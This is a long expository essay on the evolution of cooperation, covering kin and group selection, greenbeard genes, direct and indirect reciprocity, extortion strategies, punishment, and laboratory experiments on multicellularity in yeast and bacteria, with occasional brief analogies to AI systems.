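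One recent challenge to inclusive fitness is a proposal called "folk inclusive fitness", which adds the help an individual receives to the help it gives. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, object that this can count the same offspring twice. For example, a young bird that delays breeding to help its parents may later have helpers of its own, but the extra chicks raised with their help count toward the helpers' inclusive fitness.

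### The causal question

Birch (2019), in *Are kin and group selection rivals or friends?*, argues that the equivalence result relates two statistical formalisms and does not identify causes. Two methods can give the same total even if one describes the causes better. For example, some genes get into more than their share of sperm or eggs while harming the body that carries them. Selection clearly acts at two levels in this case, within bodies and between them, which a kin calculation would hide. But when two relatives meet once and then part, calling them a "group" adds little.

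Birch therefore proposes placing each case on two scales. K measures the extent to which interacting individuals are genealogical kin, and G measures how well-defined their groups are. In *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* (2024), the philosopher Hannah Rubin places colonies of clones high on both scales, and relatives who interact without forming distinct groups high on K only. Rubin places many models of human evolution high on G only, because they assume limited migration between groups too large for most members to be close kin.

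Wilson defines a group more broadly, as any set of individuals who affect one another's fitness, however briefly it lasts. Altruists do worse than others within such a set, so their success must come from differences between sets. In ProSocial World's *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection* (2017), he accuses opponents of an "averaging fallacy", in which they average a trait's fitness over all groups, find that it is high, and conclude that group selection played no part. This reasoning is fallacious, but that doesn't settle how broadly to define a group. Birch's narrower definitions have the advantage of letting researchers investigate whether kinship or group boundaries kept the altruists together.

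### No altruism without assortment

Whichever description is better, altruists must meet other altruists more often than defectors do. Frank's model makes the point neatly. Each individual divides its effort between grabbing a share from its group-mates and adding to what the group produces. If it puts a fraction x into grabbing, and the group's average is y, its fitness is

(x/y)(1 − y)ˢ.

The first factor is its share and the second is the group's success. The exponent s is how often groups compete with each other, relative to how often individuals compete inside them. Selection settles where the gain from grabbing slightly more equals the loss from belonging to a slightly greedier group. That happens when the fraction of effort spent on grabbing is

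(1 − r) / (1 − r + rs).

If r is zero, this equals 1 for every value of s, so individuals put all their effort into grabbing and none into production, even if groups compete a hundred times as often as individuals do. With r at only 0.01 and the same rate of competition between groups, grabbing takes up about half of their effort. Competition between groups can amplify the effect of a little assortment, but it does not reduce grabbing when there is no assortment.

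Someone who makes the evolutionary reply therefore cannot hold group selection in reserve for cases where cooperators and defectors mix freely. The reply has to identify what keeps altruists together, and why it will go on doing so. (Cooperation that pays the cooperator back is a different matter, because it need not be altruism at all.)

Assortment may also not be enough. When neighbours are kin because nobody moves far, they also compete for the same food and space. Frank notes that where local resources fix a group's output, restraint brings no benefit at any level of relatedness. That is why altruists lost ground in the two groups of 100 when each territory could feed only 100 animals, even though r was still 0.354.

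### Greenbeards and their mimics

Altruists could also find each other by a visible sign. Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carrier a label, the ability to recognise that label in others, and a disposition to help those who have it. Richard Dawkins later used a green beard as an example of the label, and biologists now call such genes *greenbeards*. Carriers can be unrelated by ancestry, because relatedness (r) needs to be high only at the gene for helping.

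The weakness of greenbeard altruism is that a mutant may keep the beard and stop helping. Rubin sets out Samir Okasha's explanation of why altruism among kin is less exposed to this. Okasha's argument considers a gene elsewhere in the genome that silences the altruism. Among greenbeards who are otherwise unrelated, recipients are no more likely than anyone else to carry the silencer, so it benefits its carrier by withholding help and loses nothing. Among siblings, the recipients probably carry the silencer too. Withholding help then harms the silencer's own copies, so selection works against the silencer for the same reason that it favoured the altruism. Altruists who meet only because they like the same habitat are as vulnerable to a silencer as unrelated greenbeards are.

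Biologists long doubted that greenbeards existed outside thought experiments, but they have since found several candidates. One is in the soil amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*. When food runs out, its cells gather into a stalk topped with spores. About a fifth of them die to form the stalk, which helps the others disperse. Cells recognise compatible partners by a matching pair of surface proteins, one acting as the label and the other as its receptor. Katoh-Kurasawa, Lehmann and Shaulsky (2024), in *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum*, removed the receptor gene and left the label. When mixed with normal cells, the mutants mostly avoided the stalk and produced over seven times as many spores as they did alone, while their partners' spore production fell by 24 per cent. They could cheat only partners with the same version of the label. These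 mutants are the false beards that the theory predicts, but they form hardly any spores on their own, so they depend on partners they can exploit.

Mimicry is harder when the label itself provides the benefit. In fission yeast, a gene called *gsf2* makes a sticky surface protein that binds cells into clumps. Making the protein slows growth, but clumped cells survive acid better. Wu and Han (2026), in *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast*, mixed cells that made the protein with an equal number that lacked the gene. After 36 hours the producers made up more than 80 per cent of the clumps and less than 20 per cent of the cells floating free. Some non-producers got into the clumps and reduced the producers' numbers. But when they started with one non-producer per hundred producers and added acid, the non-producers' share fell. Without acid it stayed at about 1 per cent. The producers'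 protection against non-producers therefore depends on cells faring worse without the label, at least while the danger lasts.

### Identical copies

Hamilton's list of relatives begins with clones, for whom r is 1. If every cell in a colony descends from one founder without mutation, a cell's genes perfectly predict its neighbours' genes. Hamilton's rule then becomes b > c, so when such colonies compete with others, help spreads if it adds more offspring than the helper loses. A cell that dies to save two identical cells saves twice as many copies of its genes as it loses. In Frank's model, grabbing falls to zero when r is 1. A gene that silences the help gains nothing, since the recipients would carry it too.

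A new mutation is the exception because it starts in a single cell. For that gene, r between the mutant cell and the others is zero, however alike they are otherwise, so even clonal bodies need ways to restrain cells that stop cooperating. Perfect relatedness among copies also doesn't make them related to outsiders. Under this rule, a clone that gives up everything for its copies has no reason to give anything to a stranger, and the same would hold for copies of an AI system.

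## Reciprocity, reputation and punishment

Hamilton's rule does not explain why an organism would help a non-relative. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers argued that selection can favour such help when the recipient is likely to return it. His examples were cleaner fish, the warning calls of birds and reciprocity among humans. Trivers called this "reciprocal altruism", and biologists now call it *direct reciprocity*. Strictly, help that benefits the helper over its lifetime is cooperation rather than altruism.

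### Repeated dealings

Suppose that two players of the donation game go on to another round with probability w each time, so that a partnership lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. *Tit-for-tat* is the strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying whatever the partner did in the round before. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn (b − c)/(1 − w) each. A constant defector who meets a tit-for-tat player gets b in the first round and nothing after that. In a population of tit-for-tat players, defectors therefore fail to spread if

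(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, tit-for-tat can resist defectors only if the chance of another round, w, exceeds one-third. At w = 0.5, a partnership lasts two rounds on average, and tit-for-tat earns 4 against the defector's 3. At w = 0.2, it lasts 1.25 rounds, tit-for-tat earns only 2.5, and defectors take over. The same threshold applies against a player who defects and cooperates in alternate rounds.

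The players must not know which round is the last. If they did, both would defect in it. They would then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the start. The rule also gives distant benefits the same weight as immediate ones. Nowak and Sigmund (2007), in *How Populations Cohere*, point out that such equal weighting is unlikely in nature and that discounting the future makes cooperation harder to sustain.

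This shows only that tit-for-tat can persist once everyone plays it. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors helps once, gets nothing back and scores −1, while the others score 0. If partners meet at random and w = 0.5, tit-for-tat does better than defection only when more than half the population plays it. At w = 0.9 the threshold falls to one player in eighteen, but a new strategy starts with far fewer players.

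Assortment can get it past this barrier. Let r be the chance that a tit-for-tat player meets another one while the strategy is still rare. It spreads if

r(b − c)/(1 − w) > (1 − r)c,

which requires r to exceed 0.2 at w = 0.5, and only about 0.05 at w = 0.9. Unconditional cooperators would need one-third. Long partnerships thus make a little assortment go a long way. Luck is the alternative, and Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, describe one lucky route. Players who would cooperate if somebody else started look just like defectors as long as nobody starts. They can become common by chance, and then the first player to offer cooperation profits from it.

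### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that would play a repeated social dilemma against one another. The first tournament drew 14 entries, and the simplest, tit-for-tat, submitted by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, won. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 63 programs, and tit-for-tat won again. It won both tournaments without outscoring its partner in a single match, since a program that only copies its partner's moves cannot defect more often than its partner does. Axelrod attributed its success to never defecting first, retaliating at once and forgiving at once, along with its simplicity and lack of envy.

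Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving programs and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the repeats. A more elaborate relative by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent, so it might have won the original tournament with different random numbers. The field also suited tit-for-tat. Entrants knew the results of the first tournament, which tit-for-tat had won, and many wrote programs that would cooperate with it. Players cooperated on 75 per cent of moves.

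When Knight and colleagues made 1 per cent of moves go wrong, cooperation fell to 65 per cent, and programs that cooperated a little less than average tended to do best. When they added 209 newer strategies, most of the top places went to programs that researchers had trained by machine, which cooperated with one another and exploited weaker players. The best original entry, Borufsen's, came sixteenth. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind. Tit-for-tat is a good strategy among players who are mostly ready to cooperate, but not as generally as the claim that made it famous suggested.

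### Errors and cycles

Tit-for-tat does poorly when players make mistakes because it cannot stop a cycle of retaliation. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns retaliating until another mistake changes the pattern. Over a long game, their average payoff is 1 per round, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins, instead of the 2 they would get without mistakes.

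*Generous tit-for-tat* avoids this by sometimes cooperating after a defection. If it does so with probability g, a constant defector gets gb per round in a long game. This must be less than the b − c that a cooperator gets, so g must stay below 1 − c/b, which is two-thirds here.

*Win-stay, lose-shift* repairs mistakes differently. A player using it repeats the last move after a good payoff (3 or 2) and changes it after a poor one (0 or −1). After a mistaken defection, both players defect in the next round, do poorly, and go back to cooperating. But against a constant defector, win-stay, lose-shift cooperates in every other round. The defector averages b/2, so in a long game the strategy is safe from constant defectors only if b − c > b/2, that is, if the benefit is more than twice the cost.

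Nowak and Sigmund simulated mutation and selection among strategies in a game where players sometimes make mistakes. Constant defection took over first. Then a small cluster of players close to tit-for-tat grew and displaced it, and generous tit-for-tat soon replaced them. But when everyone cooperates, nobody uses the ability to retaliate, and the population can lose it by chance, as birds on islands without predators lose the ability to fly. Unconditional cooperators may even have a slight advantage, according to *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015), because keeping track of a partner's moves takes energy. Once they are common, defectors return and the cycle begins again. "Cooperation is never a final state of evolutionary dynamics," Nowak and Sigmund write. In later simulations, win-stay, lose-shift interrupted the cycle for long periods. After an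 accidental defection, its players keep exploiting unconditional cooperators, who don't retaliate, and this stops unconditional cooperation from spreading.

The turnover has a mathematical reason. In 1987 Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved that when future rounds are likely enough, no pure strategy (one that never randomises) is evolutionarily stable. Some combination of rare rivals can always become more common relative to it.

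In a population of tit-for-tat players and a few who play tit-for-two-tats, defecting only after two defections in a row, nobody defects and both strategies earn the same. That changes when a few suspicious players join, who defect in the first round and play tit-for-tat from then on. Tit-for-two-tats overlooks their first defection and then earns 2 per round with them, while tit-for-tat and the suspicious players take turns retaliating, so tit-for-tat averages 1. Tit-for-two-tats therefore becomes more common, although anyone who defects every other round can exploit it.

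Boyd showed in 1989 that the proof depends on players never making mistakes. Mistakes occasionally test every response, which allows some strategies to be stable. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that without mistakes, evolving populations should keep moving between temporary equilibria, some more cooperative than others.

### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson surprised the field by describing strategies that let one player fix the relation between the two players' scores, whatever the other player does. Among these, *extortion* strategies guarantee their user a set multiple of the partner's gain.

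With b = 3 and c = 1, one such strategy is to cooperate five times in seven after the partner has cooperated, and never after the partner has defected. If the partner cooperates in a fraction y of rounds, the extortioner cooperates in a fraction 5y/7. Over a long game, the extortioner averages 3y − 5y/7 = 16y/7 per round and the partner averages 3 × 5y/7 − y = 8y/7, half as much. The partner can improve its own score only by cooperating more, which raises the extortioner's score twice as fast. If the partner always cooperates, it gets 1.14 per round and the extortioner gets 2.29, whereas each would get 2 if both always cooperated.

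Extortion does badly once it becomes common, because extortioners then meet each other and gain nothing. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) finds that such strategies evolve into less coercive ones, unless their users can recognise each other. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) identifies generous strategies, which forgive defectors, in the same mathematical family. In all but the smallest populations these strategies resist replacement, and they can displace the uncooperative ones.

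The reassurance holds within a single population. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) shows that extortion has much better prospects when the two players come from separate populations, as AI systems and humans would, because a successful extortioner then never has to play against its own kind. Its example is a host species that enslaves the microbes living inside it.

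*From extortion to generosity* concerns evolving populations, whereas *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports an experiment in which people played against fixed strategies. Extortion earned higher payoffs than generosity when the interaction was long and the players knew that their opponent was a computer. Even then, some players never became more cooperative, perhaps because they didn't see that cooperating would raise their own payoffs or because they deliberately refused.

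### The folk theorem

Repetition can sustain very many bargains, including an extortioner's. The *folk theorem* (so named because game theorists knew it before anyone published it) states that if future rounds are likely enough, almost any division of the gains can be an equilibrium, so long as each player gets more than it could secure alone. The players can sustain such a division by agreeing on a pattern of moves and defecting permanently if anyone departs from it.

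For example, one player might cooperate in every round and the other in every second round. The first averages 0.5 per round and the second 2.5. If w is above about 0.77, the exploited player still does better by continuing than by ending the arrangement and getting nothing. Constant defection by both players is also an equilibrium, at any value of w.

The theorem only partly supports the evolutionary reply. It makes cooperation among self-interested players unsurprising, but it doesn't guarantee that they will cooperate or share the gains fairly. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* likewise notes that repetition can help cooperation evolve without guaranteeing it. Anyone who expects a good equilibrium needs a further argument that selection will lead to it.

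### Reputation

People also cooperate with strangers they will never meet again. In *indirect reciprocity*, someone who helps one person gets help from another who has heard about it. Suppose that cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors, and that they know any given partner's record with probability q. In a population of such cooperators each earns b − c per meeting. A defector gets b whenever the partner doesn't know its record, or (1 − q)b on average. Defectors fail to spread if

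b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b.

This rule is the same as the one for repeated dealings, except that the chance of knowing a partner's record replaces the chance of meeting again. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators earn 2, while defectors earn 1.5 if partners know half of all records and 2.4 if they know a fifth. Nowak and Sigmund think that indirect reciprocity evolved together with human language, since gossip about third parties needs names and fairly complicated grammar. Online auctions also depend on indirect reciprocity.

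It isn't obvious how to score reputation. The simplest method, *image scoring*, raises a person's standing for every act of help and lowers it for every refusal. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, describes the dilemma that refusing to help a known defector lowers a person's standing, while helping one allows defectors to persist.

A better norm takes account of whom the person refused. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) found in *Stern-Judging* that selection between groups favoured a norm under which it is good to help good people and refuse bad ones, and bad to do the reverse. An observer who considers the act and the standing of both parties can assign praise and blame in 256 ways, and there are 16 rules for deciding when to help. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa checked all 4,096 combinations and found eight, now known as the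 *leading eight*, that sustain cooperation and resist invasion under certain conditions. Image scoring is not one of them, although people have followed it in some experiments.

Their analysis assumes that everyone agrees on who is good. Suppose two observers disagree about Carol and then see Dan help her. Under stern-judging, the one who thinks well of Carol now thinks well of Dan, and the other thinks badly of him. They now disagree about two people, and Dan's next act may lead them to disagree about a third. Christian Hilbe and colleagues showed in 2018 that when people form private opinions and sometimes misperceive what they see, most of the leading eight stop being stable. People therefore need to judge each other's records alike, as well as know them. Courts, credit ratings and public reviews can help people do so, but they need upkeep and people have to be able to trust them.

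### Choosing partners

In most models of repeated games, players cannot leave their partners. Graser and colleagues let them leave after any round and find a new partner, who learns nothing of their past. This seems likely to ruin cooperation, because if everyone cooperates from the first round, a player who defects once against each partner and then leaves collects 3 in every round while the others earn 2.

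New partners can solve this problem by withholding cooperation at first. Suppose that they both defect in the first round and cooperate from the second, and that each pair has an 80 per cent chance of surviving from one round to the next. Partners who stay together average 1.6 per round. A cheat who keeps moving to new partners averages only 1.33, because the first round with each one yields nothing.

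In simulations by Graser and colleagues, the option to leave a partner raised average cooperation by 42 per cent across the conditions they tried. The exact figure depends on the range of conditions, but cooperation was never lower with the option than without it. Leaving is a weak punishment while defectors are rare, because a defector whose partner leaves can exploit someone else. It works better as defectors become common. Cooperators stay with each other, so most of the players looking for a partner are defectors, who mostly meet other defectors.

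Leaving defectors creates assortment without kinship or recognisable labels, and so provides part of what altruism needs, as described in the preceding section. It doesn't end the cycles, because players who no longer leave defectors can still spread by chance. Roberts found a similar benefit when reputations are available. Image scoring with random partners produced cycles of cooperation and defection, but cooperation was nearly complete when players could choose whom to help.

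### Punishment

Reciprocity works less well in groups. If one of twenty villagers stops maintaining the irrigation ditch, the others can retaliate by stopping too, but this also hurts the nineteen who did their share. With *costly punishment*, a member instead accepts a loss to impose a larger one on the shirker alone.

Suppose that a day's work on the ditch lowers a villager's payoff by 1, and that each punisher gives up 0.2 to make each shirker lose 0.5. Four punishers are then enough that every villager does better by working than by shirking. But suppose villagers also miss a day by mistake 5 per cent of the time. A punisher with nineteen neighbours then sees an average of 0.95 lapses a day and loses 0.19 punishing them. A villager who works but leaves the punishing to others avoids that loss. These *second-order free riders* become more common relative to punishers until too few punishers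 are left to deter anyone, and then the shirkers come back.

Henrich and Boyd (2001) add that even where punishing benefits the punisher individually, punishers can increase only to a modest share of the group. The second-order problem is still smaller than the original one, because a punisher's disadvantage of 0.19 is much less than the 1 that a shirker saves when nobody punishes, and it shrinks as lapses become rarer. A fairly weak force could offset this disadvantage, and Henrich and Boyd propose a slight tendency to copy the majority.

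Others change how punishment works. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) model groups whose members first signal that they are willing to punish and go ahead only if enough others signal too. Punishers therefore avoid hopeless fights when they are rare and share the burden when they are common. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, argue that solving the second-order problem does not require selection between groups. In their model, punishers punish only some of the time, and a punished shirker may start working, which benefits the punisher. Under these assumptions, punishment evolves because it benefits the individual punisher. The assumptions are plausible for small groups whose members know one another, but less plausible for a city.

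Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, examined a stricter arrangement in which members also punish second-order free riders, those who fail to punish others. In a group that follows this rule, a custom is stable if members lose more by being punished for breaking it than by complying, and if the same is true of the duty to punish.

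That condition does not include the benefit b, so it is the same whether members are maintaining a ditch, wearing painful shoes or starving themselves, which explains the bracket in the title. Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* describes an extreme case, a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who disobeys or fails to enforce the rule. Everyone hates the rule, but no one can safely stop following it. Punishment can thus protect a value from erosion even if holding that value reduces fitness, but it will protect a harmful custom just as well. Something else has to select among customs, and competition between the groups that hold them is one candidate.

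### What partners must be able to do

These mechanisms work only if an individual's conduct now affects how others treat that individual later. Someone has to be there to respond, whether the same partner, a community that has heard what happened, or a group that punishes. Those responding also have to know who did what and agree closely enough on how to judge it.

The rule w > c/b applies when both players can do each other equal good. Suppose instead that Anna loses 1 by helping Ben, and that his help is worth some other amount to her. If Ben plays tit-for-tat, Anna does better by cooperating only if w times the value of his help exceeds 1. If his help is worth 3, the chance of another round must exceed one third, as before. If it is worth 0.5, she does better by defecting even if they are certain to keep meeting forever. Ben could still give her a reason to cooperate by punishing her when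 she defects, but only if he can make her lose more than 1.

If he can do neither, he depends on third parties. Anna may go on helping him if people whose help she needs would think badly of her for stopping. That depends on their norms, and a norm that leaves people like Ben unprotected can be just as stable as one that protects them.

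## How competing units become parts of one organism

Partners in a repeated game cooperate but remain separate individuals, each leaving its own offspring. Several times in evolution, formerly independent units have gone further and become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole, a change called a *transition in individuality*. Genes that once copied themselves separately joined into chromosomes. Two kinds of microbe merged to form the complex cell of animals and plants, where the descendants of one survive as *mitochondria*, which supply the cell with energy. Single cells gave rise to bodies, and some insects came to live in colonies where a queen lays the eggs and the workers do nearly everything else.

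These cases are the most impressive evidence for the evolutionary reply, because competition among the parts has almost ceased. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, distinguishes *fraternal* transitions, which join relatives such as the cells of a body, from *egalitarian* transitions, which join unrelated partners such as the two microbes. Something other than kinship must keep unrelated partners from outbreeding each other. For example, an animal's mitochondria can normally reach the next generation only inside an egg, so any that kill the animal before it breeds die with it.

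### Selection at two levels

David Sloan Wilson has long defended the rule that adaptation at any level requires selection at that level, and that selection at lower levels tends to undermine it. An experiment in Rainey's laboratory shows both effects. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, identical except for a fluorescent protein. The green cells grew slightly faster. Every 48 hours the experimenters discarded 30 wells and started two new ones from each of the remaining 30, using about 100 cells each time. When they chose the wells at random, green cells had taken over every well after 35 rounds, but the mixture survived when they kept the wells closest to an even mix.

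The wells reproduced only because the experimenters made them do so. How groups could begin to reproduce unaided is a puzzle, because reproduction is a complex trait that selection between groups cannot build until groups already reproduce. Rainey suggests that their surroundings can cause groups to reproduce at first. For example, bacteria might form floating mats around the reeds in a pond, with the reeds keeping the mats apart. When a mat grows too heavy and sinks, cells drifting from another mat settle on the vacant reed and found a new mat that resembles their old one. Mats that last longer therefore leave more offspring mats, even though no mat has any adaptation for reproducing, and such adaptations can evolve later.

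### How bodies and colonies restrain their parts

Most animals and plants begin life as a single cell, and this *bottleneck* prevents much of the conflict among their cells. Suppose a tenth of the cells in a group are defectors and the group founds ten new groups. If each new group starts from a large sample of cells, about a tenth of the cells in each are defectors, which then spread. If each starts from one cell, on average nine groups contain only cooperators and one contains only defectors, and that one fails. In the terms of the Price equation, the bottleneck turns all the variation into variation between groups, so selection within groups has nothing to act on until a mutation arises.

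Early in life, many animals also set aside a *germ line*, a stock of cells that will produce eggs or sperm. A mutant liver cell may multiply in ways that harm the body, but its descendants cannot become eggs or sperm, so they normally die with the body.

Genes could still compete for places in the eggs and sperm. In sexual species a parent carries two copies of most genes and passes on one of them, normally with equal chances, so neither copy can gain at the other's expense. If the chances were unequal, harmful genes could spread. A rare gene that got into 90 per cent of its carriers' offspring would become more common even if it cut the number of those offspring by 40 per cent, because 0.9 × 0.6 is 0.54, more than the usual 0.5. House mice have a set of linked genes that males with one copy pass to more than half of their offspring. But the harm also falls on every other gene in the body,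 so, as Egbert Leigh argued in 1971, selection favours genes elsewhere in the genome that restore equal chances.

Bees enforce a similar rule on one another. Honeybee workers do not mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker shares half of her genes with a son and a quarter with a brother, so her genes do best if she lays eggs herself. Her share in other workers' sons depends on how many males the queen has mated with. If n fathers contribute equally, it averages

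1/8 + 1/(4n).

A honeybee worker shares a quarter of her genes, on average, with the queen's sons, but less than that with other workers' sons if the queen has mated with more than two males. Queens commonly mate with ten or more. A worker therefore passes on more of her genes if she eats other workers' eggs and spares the queen's. Workers do this so thoroughly that only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son. Eating an egg takes little effort, so the second-order free-rider problem found in human punishment hardly arises. Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks compared ten species of bees and wasps in 2006 and found that fewer workers try to lay where policing is more effective, so some of the workers' apparent altruism is a response to enforcement.

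A cancer cell counts as a defector because it uses the body's food and oxygen but no longer limits its own growth. Bodies have evolved several defences against cancer. Damaged cells destroy themselves, and immune cells kill many of those that don't. The ends of the chromosomes also shorten at each division, so a line of cells eventually can no longer divide, though most human cancers evolve a way to rebuild the ends.

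A tumour that kills its host usually dies with it. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes exceptions in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish. Certain cancers in these animals pass from one host to another and have become evolving lineages that can survive a host's death.

### Snowflake yeast

The ancient transitions left few traces of their early stages, but biologists can reproduce something like those stages in the laboratory. Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, began with ten populations of ordinary single-celled yeast. Each day they let the tubes stand for 45 minutes and moved only the bottom hundredth of the liquid to fresh medium, which favoured anything that sank quickly. After a week they replaced the wait with a few seconds in a centrifuge. Within 60 transfers, branched clusters shaped like snowflakes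 dominated every population. The clusters had a 34 per cent advantage over single cells when fast sinking was favoured, and apparently a 10 per cent disadvantage when sinking did not matter.

A single mutation is enough to make yeast grow in snowflake-shaped clusters, because it leaves daughter cells attached to their mothers. A cluster reproduces when a branch breaks off. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* explains that each branch descends from one cell, so the clusters' shape alone puts new clusters through a genetic bottleneck, and they need no special adaptation against cheats.

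To test whether selection was acting on the clusters themselves, Ratcliff and colleagues then gave some populations 5 minutes to settle and others 15 or 25. They measured the size at which a cluster sheds a branch, a trait that no single cell has. After 35 more transfers, clusters given only 5 minutes were growing to more than twice their ancestors' size before shedding one.

More of the cells had also begun to destroy themselves. Dead cells form weak links where branches can break off, so a large cluster can shed more, smaller offspring. As cell death increased, offspring shrank from 40 per cent of the parent's size to less than 20 per cent. To test whether cell death was the cause, the researchers used acetate to kill more cells in an early strain, and its offspring became smaller too. A cell that dies this way leaves no descendants, but the cells it helps are its clones, so selection can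 favour the sacrifice under Hamilton's rule.

In a longer experiment, reported in *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023) selected snowflake yeast for size through 600 daily rounds. In all five populations that grew without oxygen, the clusters became visible to the naked eye. They grew from about 100 cells to about 450,000, and went from weaker than gelatin to as tough as wood.

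The bottleneck seems to be essential. Pentz, MacGillivray and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles*, compared snowflakes with a yeast whose free-floating cells stick together in clumps. They evolved 20 populations of each for 24 weeks, selecting for fast growth and then fast sinking. Selection improved the snowflakes mainly as groups, but the clumping yeast mainly as individual cells. The clumping yeast came to sink 12 times faster than its ancestor, but gained almost nothing from this when the two competed in the same tube, because the ancestor's cells joined the same clumps. Assortment averaged 0.06 in the clumps, compared with 1 in snowflakes. The snowflakes sank only about 30 per cent faster than their ancestor, but had a 28 per cent advantage over it during sinking.

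The same difference appears in nature. Multicellular life has evolved more than 50 times, but its complex forms (animals, plants, fungi, and red and brown algae) all grow by cells staying together after they divide. Pentz and colleagues note that history or habitat might have explained this pattern equally well, which is why the experiment matters. They also found that the snowflakes had a drawback. Chance had more influence on which of their mutations survived, because a helpful mutation starts out in only a few clusters.

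Yeast may evolve multicellularity unusually easily. *Aspects of Multicellularity in Saccharomyces cerevisiae Yeast* points out that its distant ancestors were multicellular, so the clusters are a return to an old form. This objection applies less to *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation*, in which single-celled algae lived with a predator for 50 weeks. Multicellular structures evolved in two of the five populations and in none of the controls. Clusters can also be lost. In *Disadvantages and benefits of evolved unicellularity versus multicellularity in budding yeast*, clumping yeast evolved back into single cells when the experimenters kept the cells that stayed near the top of the tube.

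### Cheats that became seeds

Snowflake yeast largely avoids internal conflict, but mats of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* sink once cells that make no glue become common. In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) asked whether these cheats could also seed new mats.

The researchers grew each mat from one glue-making cell for six days. The mat had to stay intact and also produce some cheats, which made no glue. The researchers moved only the cheats to a fresh tube, where mutants that made glue again had to appear within three days. One of these mutants founded the next mat. At first the cycle depended on chance mutations, and when 120 lines had to repeat it without replacement, all had died out by the sixth generation. In the main experiment, the researchers arranged 120 lines in 15 sets of eight. Whenever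 a line failed, they replaced it with a copy of a surviving line from the same set, so lines that reliably completed the cycle left more offspring.

After ten generations, the evolved lines left more offspring mats than their ancestors had, but each mat contained fewer cells. The statistical evidence was weaker for the gain in mats than for the loss of cells. In a second treatment, the researchers removed the cheats and founded each new mat directly from a glue-making cell. Mats again reproduced better, but they also contained more cells, so better cell growth was enough to explain the improvement. Groups did better while their cells did worse only when cheats were part of the life cycle.

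The most successful line had evolved a genetic switch. A fault in its DNA repair made copying errors frequent at one spot in a gene that controls glue production, and these errors turned production off and on again. In *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025) continued the line for ten more generations. When they repaired the fault, lines died out more often. In one of the treatments without the switch, a fault in another repair gene produced a new switch.

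Hammerschmidt and colleagues described their result as a "decoupling" of group fitness from cell fitness. Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022), three of whom worked on the original study, argue in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* that this wording is wrong. They prove that the two must be equal if measured over the same long period, provided the mixture of group sizes has stabilized. For example, if the number of mats doubles in every cycle and the average mat keeps a million cells, the number of cells also doubles in every cycle. The experiment had measured mats over a whole cycle and cells over only part of one. Cells did worse within each mat, but their descendants could do better over many cycles because there were more mats.

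### Alexander's two layers

Scott Alexander, who wrote *Meditations on Moloch*, has also used this biology to answer the erosion argument. In his story *The Goddess of Everything Else* (2015), the Goddess of Cancer orders all living things to "KILL CONSUME MULTIPLY CONQUER". Her rival, the Goddess of Everything Else, never asks them to disobey, but shows single cells that they will multiply further if they join into bodies. When the bodies fight, she unites them into packs and hives, and later she unites warring tribes into civilisations. Each union succeeds because it competes better, and each produces larger competitors. At the end she tells humans that nothing remains of their drive to conquer, and they spread contentedly among the stars.

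The last step does not follow from the earlier ones. Each earlier union did better than rivals that had not united, but the final union has no rivals, so selection between unions cannot explain why it forms or what keeps it peaceful.

In *Studies On Slack*, Alexander argues that selection can produce restraint for the good of a group when a larger unit carries rules that bind the smaller units inside it, and those rules themselves evolve. Foxes don't meet these conditions because no shared set of rules binds them all. They breed until they have eaten most of the rabbits and then starve, and a fox that bred less would lose out to the others. In bodies, which do meet the conditions, selection among cells favours cancer during a single lifetime, but selection among bodies favours inherited genes that prevent it. Alexander thinks companies meet them too. Each worker might prefer to watch videos,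 and each executive to flatter the boss, but companies whose rules reward good work should outcompete the rest.

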